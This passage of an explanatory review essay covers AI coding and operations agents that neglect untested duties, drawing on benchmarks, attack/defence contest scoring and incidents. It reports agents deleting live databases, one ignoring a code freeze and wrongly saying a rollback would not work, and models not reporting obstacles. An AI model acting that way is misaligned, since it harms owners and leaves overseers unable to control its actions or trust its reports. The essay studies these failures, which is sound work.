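The split between the two kinds of failure is much less certain than the total, which comes from running tests. A single model judged which kind each failure was, and Feng and colleagues report no human check of those particular labels. The right label can also be unclear. For example, one could describe the Django function as missing a dummy check (an omission) or as returning too early (an act). A missing security check in new code can nearly always be described both ways, so a different labeller could reasonably have produced quite different percentages.

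### Can a second model find what is missing?

A guard model is a second model that reads an agent's task and actions and flags problems. Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench, a benchmark that tests whether guard models can spot unfulfilled obligations.

The researchers first had agents built on four models attempt 1,000 tasks from existing benchmarks, which involved fixing bugs, adding features and working at a command line. This produced 5,684 usable logs. Most contained nothing relevant to safety, which matters when comparing these results with the SusVibes figures. GPT-5.6-Sol picked out the logs that might contain unfulfilled obligations and drafted a list of the obligations in each. For each log with omissions, the researchers repeated the task until they had a run with none. Two experienced software engineers then independently corrected the lists. They agreed on the complete list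 for 82.2% of the logs before discussing their differences, and they threw out ambiguous cases.

The final benchmark has 120 logs with unfulfilled obligations and 120 without. The first 120 contain 339 obligations, an average of 2.83 per log. Most concern exposed data, forged identities, tampering or access that should have ended. Only 19 fall outside these categories, and service availability is just one of several subjects they cover, so the benchmark provides little evidence about availability.

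Each model reads a task and a log, then lists what the agent still had to do. The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 166 of the 339 true obligations, a recall of 48.97%. It reported at least one missing step in 93% of the logs that had any, but gave a correct and complete list for only 9.17% of those logs. It also reported missing steps in 21% of the logs that had none. The more cautious DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found only 32% of the true obligations, but about 90% of those it listed were real.

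Three of the 14 were existing guard models, trained to recognise unsafe content or actions. None found more than 5.6% of the obligations, and one, Llama Guard 3, listed none. Feng and colleagues think this is partly because safety training focuses on forbidden actions.

Obligations were harder to find when a log contained several. Averaged over five models, recall fell from 58.33% for logs with one obligation to 23.56% for logs with five, and no model produced a complete list for any log with five. Recall also fell from 42.82% when the earliest obligation arose at most four actions before the end to 25.48% when it arose more than sixteen actions before. These two effects may overlap, since a log with more obligations is more likely to contain an early one.

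Feng and colleagues then trained their own guard model, ObligationGuard, from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. To get many logs with known omissions, they had GPT-5.6-Sol plan each omission first and write the log around it. In one example, an agent decrypts a backup to disk to restore lost invoices but never deletes the decrypted copy. Training on 40,000 such examples raised the model's recall from 15.34% to 57.52%, above that of every existing model tested. The share of logs for which it gave a correct and complete list rose from 0.83% to 21.67%.

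GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the training examples, drafted the benchmark's answers and judged whether a model's answer matched them, so ObligationGuard may have partly learned GPT-5.6-Sol's idea of an obligation. The judging is a smaller worry because human reviewers agreed with 95% of a sample of 400 matching decisions. An experiment whose outcome depended on SusVibes' security tests provides more convincing evidence.

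### Did the agent miss the gap or ignore it?

In that experiment, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B attempted all 186 SusVibes tasks. The researchers compared three versions that continued from the point where the agent first tried to stop. They let it stop in one, asked it to recheck its work for safety problems in another, and gave it a guard model's list of unfulfilled obligations in the third. The agent received help at most once.

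| Help when the agent tried to stop | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% (12 tasks) |
| A reminder to recheck | 26.9% | 8.1% (15 tasks) |
| A list from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% (23 tasks) |
| A list from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% (28 tasks) |

In one run, the agent added a persistent login and tried to stop at step 24, although the server would still accept an expired session, the same gap as in the Rdiffweb run described earlier. The untrained Qwen3-8B, acting as the guard model, suggested deleting the login cookie when a user logs out, which would not have closed the gap. ObligationGuard's list included rejecting expired sessions. The agent then added that check, and its code passed both sets of tests.

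Of the four reasons for neglect, failure to notice best fits the results. If the agent had noticed a gap but left it because closing it earned nothing, a request to recheck for safety problems should usually have been enough. That request produced only three additional secure solutions, which could be chance. When ObligationGuard supplied a list, the agent fixed 16 of the 39 solutions that had worked but were insecure, so in those cases it could do the work and did so once the work was named. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the task descriptions contained no security advice to forget.

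But the agent's training may still be the underlying cause, because this experiment can't show whether the agent searched superficially or searched thoroughly and failed. It also covers only one agent model. And 20 of the 39 insecure solutions stayed insecure even with ObligationGuard, either because the list omitted the problem or because the agent failed to fix it.

Zhao and colleagues had tried giving the agent hints before it started. Their standard instructions already included a general reminder about security. When they also told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the number of working and secure solutions rose from 22 to 28 out of 186. When the agent instead chose the likely types from a list before starting, it produced 27 secure solutions, but the number of working solutions fell from 106 to 93. Some solutions that had been secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent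 concentrated on security and missed ordinary requirements.

The agent picked about seven types of weakness per task. Among the solutions that worked but were insecure, its picks included about 56% of the correct types. So in many of these failures, the agent had identified the right type of weakness and wrote the flaw anyway. Naming the specific missing step seems to help more than naming a type of weakness, although the two research groups used different agents and gave their advice at different times.

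### Code that maintainers would send back

Security holes are only one kind of unfinished work. Software also needs tests and documentation. These don't make a new feature work any better today, but they let the next person who changes the code see how it works and tell whether they have broken it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic grading with a full review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

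Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four acceptable, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers had needed to do a task from scratch. Submissions that failed the tests had these problems about as often, so upkeep was not noticeably better when the agent succeeded at the main task.

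Four runs are far too few to estimate a reliable rate, and the model is now old. Both projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. METR suggested that agents may do better on projects with lower standards.

METR (2026) followed in March with a larger study. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without being told who or what had written each one. The newest models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. This figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

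The later study doesn't update the finding about missing tests, because METR told the maintainers to ignore them out of fairness to the agents, which hadn't been instructed to write proper tests. The study does show some progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed but was badly written, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality. METR also expects better instructions to solve many of the remaining problems. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally receive comments and revise.

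### Skipping what the task did ask for

An agent can also skip work that its owner asked for in writing if no test checks it. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. The runs came from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The TestJack tool uses a language model to split each task description into separate requirements and look for any that the agent's code might violate. For each suspected violation, the model writes a new test. The test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and the agent's code fails it. A second model then verifies that the task requires what the test checks.

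TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 runs, or 34.4%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of bug fixes, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new tasks with handwritten tests. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of the violations. Without it, the overall rate would be about 19%, so the 34.4% depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks.

One violation involved Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record which image files belong to each album, and the description explicitly required a new database column and a full rescan of the music collection. The official evaluation ran one test, which checked only that the scanner collected image file names. An agent built on GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the scanner and passed, but it never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store what the scanner found. The benchmark didn't run Navidrome's existing database tests, which failed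 on the agent's code with an error message naming the missing column.

TestJack mostly measures stated requirements like this one. The database column isn't strictly an upkeep duty, because the owner asked for it as part of the main objective. But the result matters for upkeep because it shows that an agent may skip a duty even when the task states it.

The audit probably undercounts neglect of unstated duties. When a requirement is only implied, TestJack counts a violation only if at most half of the models with passing runs on the task usually skip it. If more than half usually skip it, TestJack classifies the task description as unclear, which excludes any implied duty that most models neglect. The rule is a sensible way to avoid faulting agents for ambiguous instructions, and some of the excluded cases really are ambiguous. In one of them, the description never said what a new status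 flag should mean when automatic scrolling is off, and all 30 runs chose a different meaning from the reference solution.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that agents may recognise an implied requirement but skip it, because test-based rewards give no credit for it and instructions for coding agents often call for minimal changes. This conjecture is plausible and agrees with the theory, but they did not test it experimentally. The small effect of the reminder in Feng and colleagues' experiment is evidence against it, at least for security checks.

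### Settings that nobody puts back

Similar omissions occur outside programming. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 simulated iPhone tasks with unstated requirements. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. On average, it met 72.7% of the requirements per task.

This is a poor guide to how often phone assistants fail, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the tasks to be difficult. They had a model revise each draft task until an agent failed it, up to a maximum number of attempts. They kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one succeeded, which ensured that every task was possible.

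Many of the failures were small omissions at the end of a job. When one user asked for fewer distractions while reading, agents turned off the ocean sounds the user had been playing and never turned them back on. Agents made this kind of mistake in 58% of the tasks that involved temporary changes. In another task, the user wanted to archive old documents, and 68% of agents archived files that were still waiting for legal review because they didn't run the one extra command that would have shown each file's review status.

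Extra reasoning raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points each, and other models didn't improve or got slightly worse. This makes sense if the missing fact is in a file or setting the agent never opened, since the agent can't deduce a file's review status by thinking longer.

### Obstacles that go unreported

If an agent can't do part of its work, it should at least tell the owner. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. An owner who isn't told that a file is missing has no reason to look for it.

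The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. GPT-6 Astra was itself an improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A developer can therefore steadily reduce its models' misbehaviour while they get worse at something they should do.

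OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An agent that has run into a missing file already has that information in its log, so it can follow a general instruction to report obstacles. A general reminder to recheck for safety problems helps an agent much less if it hasn't found the problem.

### Twice the output and no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the company later reverted did not rise, though a rise might be expected if agents leave so much undone.

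This is good evidence against the idea that code written with AI is mostly broken. Benchmarks grade an agent's first attempt, but these developers could correct the code before submitting it, and reviewers could ask for changes. The study also found no sign that AI-written changes needed more rounds of revision than others, although reviewers commented on them more.

The share of changes that are reverted is much weaker evidence about upkeep. Developers usually revert a change because it causes visible trouble, and a missing test or a session that never expires may cause none for months. The researchers warn that the share doesn't measure defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain, and that the growing number of changes dilutes it. Even if the share stays the same, twice as many changes means twice as many reversals. AI use also wasn't assigned at random, so developers may have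 used it mainly for safer changes.

The company also kept up with the extra code partly by having people review less of it. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. METR's maintainers found problems that automatic tests had missed, but only because they read the code. Whether AI reviewers can replace them depends on how well the AI spots missing work. The best existing model found just under half of the missing work on ObligationBench.

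## What happens when an agent must defend a system and keep it available?

In the coding tests, nobody was using or attacking the software while the agent worked on it. An agent that looks after a live system has a harder job, because a patch can cause an outage. Attack/defence hacking contests test both security and availability. Each team runs its own copy of the same vulnerable services and patches it to keep intruders out. It earns points by breaking into the other team's copy and capturing "flags" (secret strings in protected files). An automatic checker keeps testing whether the services work, and a team loses points when they don't. A team that switched everything off would keep intruders out but lose all its points for availability.

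### Patching without an outage

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 15-minute matches between AI teams on Hack The Box, an online platform for hacking practice. Each team had one agent to attack and another to defend, all built on Claude Sonnet 4. Each match had two teams, making 46 team deployments.

| Result | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the other team's machine | 28.3% (13) |
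| Defender found a vulnerability | 60.9% (28) |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% (25) |
| Defender patched and the team kept full availability | 23.9% (11) |
| The team also kept intruders out | 15.2% (7) |

According to the match results, 11 of the 25 teams that patched something kept full availability (44%), compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing (67%). This fits the idea that patching is risky, but the difference could be chance, and the machines varied from match to match. The patch itself also wasn't always to blame when a team that patched lost availability. Defenders often lost availability points by changing settings that had nothing to do with a vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

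A team that broke a service did not count as having full availability, even if it quickly repaired the service. The measures for patching and keeping intruders out were more lenient. One patch was enough to count as patching, however many flaws remained, and a team could keep intruders out simply because its opponent attacked badly.

Some defenders both secured their system and kept it available. In one match, the defender found a service running with a dangerous debugging option. It backed up the startup script, removed the option and restarted the service. It also fixed two flaws in a web application. Its team kept every availability point and let nobody in.

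Balassone and colleagues asked whether AI is better at attack or defence. Defenders patched something significantly more often than attackers gained access, but the advantage disappeared when a defence counted as successful only if the system also stayed fully available. The researchers describe this result as near parity, but 46 deployments are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13.6 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 in the attackers'.

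### Winning with 50 availability points out of 200

The platform added each team's attack and availability scores. A team could earn up to 300 points for attack (100 for an ordinary user's flag and 200 for the administrator's) and up to 200 for availability. The platform awarded the availability points in two instalments of up to 100, each based on all the checks up to that point.

One team captured both flags but kept only 50 of its 200 availability points. It won 350 to 100 against a team that kept 100 availability points and captured nothing. The winner could have left its services down for the whole match and still won 300 to 100, and it would have beaten even an opponent with perfect availability. In another match, one team captured a 100-point flag but lost 100 availability points, so it drew 200–200 with a team that captured nothing and had no outages.

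These trades were rare because the agents were weak attackers. Only one of the 46 teams captured both flags. In 10 of the 11 matches with a winner, both teams captured the same number of flags, so availability decided the result. Ignoring availability would have been a poor plan for most of these teams, but it could work for an agent that reliably captured both flags.

### Separate agents for attack and defence

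The study can't show whether an agent would neglect defence in order to attack, because the attacker had no services to look after and the defender had nothing to gain from attacking. The defender also had instructions to keep services running and a warning about the checks, so availability was a stated duty. The matches therefore measure how well an agent can patch a system without breaking it. People sometimes had to step in and redirect the agents, so the results don't reflect the agents' ability alone.

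In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran longer, 20-minute matches on ten services. They work at Alias Robotics, which also contributed to the first study, and they tested the company's own model, alias1. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two services, drew on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, drew on five and lost on two. Services often worked only partly or became unreachable, which the researchers call "catastrophic defensive failures".

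Their scoring also added points, but it penalized outages more heavily. The flags were again worth 100 and 200 points. Every minute, a team gained 13 points for a healthy service and lost 5 for a failing one, so each minute of outage set it back 18 points compared with staying up. Capturing the 200-point flag made up for about 11 minutes of outage. A service that was down for all 20 minutes set its team back 360 points, more than the 300 the team could earn from both flags on the other side's copy. But a team that captured every 200-point flag won immediately, whatever the state of its own services.

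Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also compared several agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, on two easy services. They remark that most of the programs favoured either attack or defence instead of keeping up both. Each program again ran a separate attacker and defender, so a program whose attacker was better than its defender would have shown the same pattern without neglecting either duty.

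*Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper on game theory, contains the closest experiment to a single agent with both jobs. Its software turns the log of an agent's work into a map of possible attack routes, calculates where defence would help most, and adds advice to the agent's instructions. Teams with this advice played against teams without it. In one variant, a team's attacker and defender shared a map and context but kept separate roles.

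Advice helped defenders more than attackers. On one service, teams that advised only the defender won 57.1% of their matches and lost 28.6%, while teams that advised only the attacker won 33.3% and lost 42.9%. On another service, where uptime mattered more, teams that advised only the defender won 25% and lost 15%, while teams that advised only the attacker won 19% and lost 23.8%. With at most 25 matches per pairing, the differences on the second service amount to one or two matches.

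None of these experiments gave one agent both jobs. A direct test would do so and vary only the number of points a flag is worth. If the agent spent fewer of its steps on defence as flags became more valuable, that would show it trading defence for reward.

### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

DARPA, the US military's research agency, used a different kind of score in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between fully automatic systems that ended with a final in 2016. The systems had to find and patch flaws in programs they had never seen. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who worked on the scoring, point out that a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The score therefore had to measure whether a patched program still worked. For each program, it was

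$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the patched program failed functional tests or used much more time or memory than the original. Security measured how well the program resisted attacks. Evaluation was a bonus for proving that a flaw existed. The designers multiplied the three scores because they didn't want a system to win by excelling at only one.

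To see the difference, suppose a team has 10 units of effort, and each unit earns either 30 attack points or 20 availability points.

| Units on attack | Units on availability | Points added | Points multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 270 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 5 | 250 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 230 | 12,600 |
| 0 | 10 | 200 | 0 |

If the scores are added, the team loses 20 points and gains 30 for every unit it moves from availability to attack, so the best plan is to put everything into attack. Raising the value of availability above 30 points per unit would just make the team abandon attack. With diminishing returns, the best plan could include some of both. If the scores are multiplied, the team scores zero if it neglects either task entirely, and an even split is best. Making attack points ten times as valuable wouldn't change the best split, because every product would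 be ten times as large.

Multiplying is much better at preventing total neglect than slight neglect. If an agent starts from the even split and moves one unit from availability to attack, the product falls by only 4%.

It also matters which factors can reach zero, because those factors make the duties they measure compulsory. In the contest's qualifying round, security was zero unless the patched program blocked at least one of the organisers' known attacks, and otherwise ranged up to 2. Evaluation was 2 for a system that proved a flaw and 1 for one that didn't. A system that did everything perfectly scored 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, one that only defended scored 2, and one that only attacked scored 0.

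The same idea could be applied to the match that ended 350 to 100. Suppose each team's availability points are divided by 200, then multiplied by an attack factor that rises from 1 for no flags to 2 for both. The winning team would score 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and its opponent 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the match would be a draw. If the winning team's services had been down throughout, it would have scored zero. Multiplying the raw availability and attack scores would work badly, because all 40 teams that captured no flag would score zero.

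### When doing nothing takes third place

In the Cyber Grand Challenge final, the scoring formula still multiplied its terms, but the security term could no longer be zero. It was 1 if any competitor attacked the program successfully and 2 otherwise. A system could therefore make up for poor security by attacking others. One that left its own program vulnerable but successfully attacked every competitor could score 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, the same as one with a secure program that attacked nobody (1 × 2 × 1 = 2).

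Availability still dropped to zero for one round whenever a system replaced a program. The designers wanted this to imitate the high cost of downtime in practice. A system that proves no flaws itself earns 1 point per round if competitors successfully attack its unpatched program in every round. Patching earns it 0 points in the first round and 2 in each later one, so it breaks even after two rounds and gains from then on. But if nobody attacks the program successfully, the system already earns 2 points per round, so patching loses it 2 points with no later gain.

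The blog post *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) estimates from the published data that a system that did nothing at all would have taken third place with 258,500 points. The winner scored 270,042 out of a possible 568,800. The totals imply that competitors made successful attacks in only 259 of 1,422 cases, where a case is one program in one round. In the other 82%, an unpatched program would have received full marks for security.

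The estimate may be too high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against an idle system. Fuzyll thinks the result mainly reflects how hard the task was and how incomplete the systems were. But the final, unlike the qualifying round, did not test programs against flaws the organisers already knew about, so a system lost points for neglected security only if a competitor exploited it. Owners usually find out about a missing patch in the same way, when someone exploits the flaw.

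### What newer models can do

In its later AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA (2025) had seven finalist teams build systems that use large language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, test current models on similar work with a multiplied score. They inserted flaws into real open-source projects to create 250 tasks. The agent receives the project and a description of the threats it faces, but isn't told what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. It has one hour to find and fix it. The score is

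$$R = S \times F$$

where $S$ is 1 if the patch blocks the researchers' attacks and $F$ is 1 if the project's existing functions still pass their tests. Otherwise each is 0. A patch that secures the project but breaks a function therefore earns no more than leaving the flaw in place.

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%, and GLM 5.3, the weakest of the 11 models, in 42.0%. These rates are far above the 23.9% of Claude Sonnet 4 teams that patched something and kept full availability, but the tasks differed. The newer agents had four times as long, faced no live attacker, and had to leave the software working at the end rather than keep a service running throughout.

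An owner who depends on an agent for defence also needs it to succeed consistently. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 of the 250 tasks (55%), and Claude Opus 5.5 on 132 (53%). Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once (198, compared with 182 for Astra), but that matters less to an owner who can't tell which of several patches is correct.

A patch scores zero whether it left the flaw open or broke a function, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues don't report the two kinds of failure separately. Separate counts would help in choosing a remedy, because an agent that misses flaws needs help finding them, while one that breaks functions needs better tests to run before it finishes.

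The functional tests can also miss damage. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in the programming language PHP that made a function for generating lists crash on certain inputs. The developers' patch stopped the crash and preserved the intended behaviour. A more defensive patch also stopped it but rejected some valid inputs, such as a number paired with a digit in quotation marks. Both patches passed the tests that existed before the fix, and only a new test that the developers had written alongside their patch exposed the difference.

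Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs with developer-written tests of this kind. They found that newer models were better at stopping the original crash but only marginally better on the developers' tests. If a scorer relied only on PHP's older tests, the defensive patch would get full marks for security and function, even though it would break programs that use the rejected inputs. CWE-bench reduces the risk of missing such damage by having people review every task and its checks.

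## What do incidents with deployed agents show about neglected upkeep?

The best-known incidents with deployed agents in 2025 and 2026 were destructive acts, such as deleting a live database, rather than failures to act. Neglected upkeep made the damage worse, but people were responsible for most of that neglect, such as keeping backups in the wrong place or giving an agent too much access. Agents that run shops provide clearer examples of neglecting their own duties.

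### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It came across a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The deleted volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

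The agent should have checked which environment the volume belonged to. That was the agent's duty because nobody else knew it was about to delete anything. Its instructions also forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule didn't literally cover storage volumes, but its purpose clearly did.

People were responsible for the backups, and nobody had asked the agent to look after them. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so PocketOS lost access to both at once, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. Crane blames Railway for this design, but Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the owner of vital data should normally keep a copy somewhere else.

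The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane was helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data. It also changed its API, the interface through which programs send it commands. Owners can now undo a program's deletion of a volume for 48 hours, as they already could for deletions made through the website (Railway, 2026).

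### Replit and the ignored freeze

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr, the software community Lemkin founded, says the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters.

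The missing safeguard was a separate database for development. Replit had designed its platform so that development work and the live app shared one. SaaStr partly accepts the blame for not checking, since nobody there had imagined that the database was shared.

After the deletion, the agent itself had a duty to tell Lemkin accurately what he could still recover. It told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) wouldn't work, but he then recovered the data himself. According to SaaStr, the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have lacked the information. If so, it should have said that it didn't know.

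Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and giving the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a mode that lets the agent discuss plans but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the new mode would enforce a freeze.

### Amazon's disputed outage

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report on an outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Amazon disagrees with the newspaper's account. According to the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system's environment, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers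 could proceed without it.

Amazon replied in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI* (2026) that the cause was user error. Somebody had misconfigured a role, which sets what a user or program may do, and Amazon says this could have happened with any tool. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS.

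The two accounts of the December outage can both be true. The misconfigured role explains why a person or an agent could delete the environment, but Amazon's reply doesn't explain why the deletion happened. Amazon's staff were responsible for limiting the role and requiring a second approval. If the newspaper is right about Kiro's choice, the agent also neglected to keep the service available while replacing it. Kubernetes' "Recreate" method leaves the same gap in availability.

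Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Like Railway's undo period and Replit's separate databases, this is a sensible precaution whatever caused the agent's behaviour. But all three work by restricting or reversing what an agent does, so they offer little protection when an agent fails to do something.

### A shop with nobody on the schedule

Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents in real businesses, has put agents in charge of shops and cafés. People do the physical work, but Fortune (2026) reports that the agents make the decisions, including whom to hire. One agent, Luna, runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages Andon Market in San Francisco. According to SFist (2026), Luna's only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff.

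This was an omission, since the shop would also have had no staff if Luna had done nothing. Drawing up the schedule was clearly Luna's duty, because Blooloop reports that Luna had chosen the opening hours and hired the employees, so nobody else was in a position to do it.

An unstaffed shop sells very little, so Luna's goal gave it a strong reason to do this work. The theory of omitted rewards therefore explains this case poorly. Luna more likely didn't notice the task or lost track of it.

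Luna seems to have forgotten a duty in a later incident at the same shop. It had written an attendance policy for employees, but The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that it lost track of the policy, and one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its own rules, and Luna dismissed the employee. Because Luna wrote the policy and acted once reminded, this is better evidence of forgetting than the formatting experiments described earlier, but it is a single case. Luna may instead have remembered the policy and given lateness a low priority until Andon Labs raised it.

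An earlier experiment, Project Vend, shows why a shop agent might forget. The AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent, called Claudius, had a tool for writing notes. Anything Claudius didn't write down, or didn't look up again, could no longer affect its decisions. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, its task was to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

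The Decoder reports that Claudius had been guessing prices, and that in a second phase of the experiment the developers required it to research and calculate them. They also gave it inventory lists with purchase prices and a web browser for comparing prices. Anthropic found that Claudius became much better at finding products and setting profitable prices, although the company hadn't trained a model specially for shopkeeping. So an agent can start doing neglected work without any change to its reward. But the developers changed the instructions and the tools together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

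### Filling a mailbox on purpose

In a laboratory, researchers can deliberately cause a shortage and watch whether an agent deals with it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and long-term memory. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Some agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and others Kimi K2.5, an open model.

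In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember every conversation. Each agent started a file about the researcher that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent at least ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, until the mail server stopped working. The agents didn't warn their owner that they were using more and more storage. The owner knew only because the researcher had asked for measurements.

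The mail server became overloaded because nobody deleted the attachments or reported the problem. The attachments would have accumulated even if the agents had done nothing. But the agents had created the memory files themselves, and so had taken on the job of keeping them to a reasonable size.

In another test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to put a timestamp in a file and watch for the file to become out of date. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It still left the two programs running and offered to build a larger version.

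In this case, Ash could describe the problem but didn't fix it. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an agent fixed many security holes once a guard model had listed them. One possible reason is that the guard model gave that agent a list of what it still had to do, whereas the researcher had only asked Ash a hypothetical question.

The same researcher also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. That is only roughly the length of a short novel, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped the total from growing. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. But when a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.

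The agents also had two tools well suited to continuous duties: a check-in every 30 minutes, at which the agent worked through a checklist it could edit, and a scheduler for jobs at fixed times. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents rarely used these tools to plan their own work, even when their owners told them to act independently, and usually asked for detailed instructions instead. Software faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running, which may partly explain this. But even after an update fixed some of the faults, the researchers didn't see agents use the tools this way without explicit instructions.

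These tests show that such failures can happen, and the researchers knew exactly what had led to each one. They didn't estimate how often agents fail, and because they were looking for weaknesses, an ordinary owner might see far fewer failures. They didn't repeat the tests with a different reward or an explicit instruction to look after storage, so they can't say what would have prevented the neglect.

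### Why quiet neglect rarely becomes an incident

Incident reports leave out neglect that hasn't yet caused visible harm. PocketOS's token had too many permissions, and its backups were in the wrong place, long before the deletion, but neither problem would have made the news by itself. An agent that never tests a backup causes no visible harm until somebody needs to restore one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort how common each failure appears. Suppose 100 agents each delete a live database in a year, and 1,000 agents each fail to test a backup. Every owner of a deleted database notices, and half report it publicly, making 50 reports. Only 2% of the other owners, or 20, need their backup that year, and 10 of them find that it doesn't work. If half of those 10 report it, there are 5 reports. Deletions then appear ten times as common as untested backups, although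 they are only a tenth as common.

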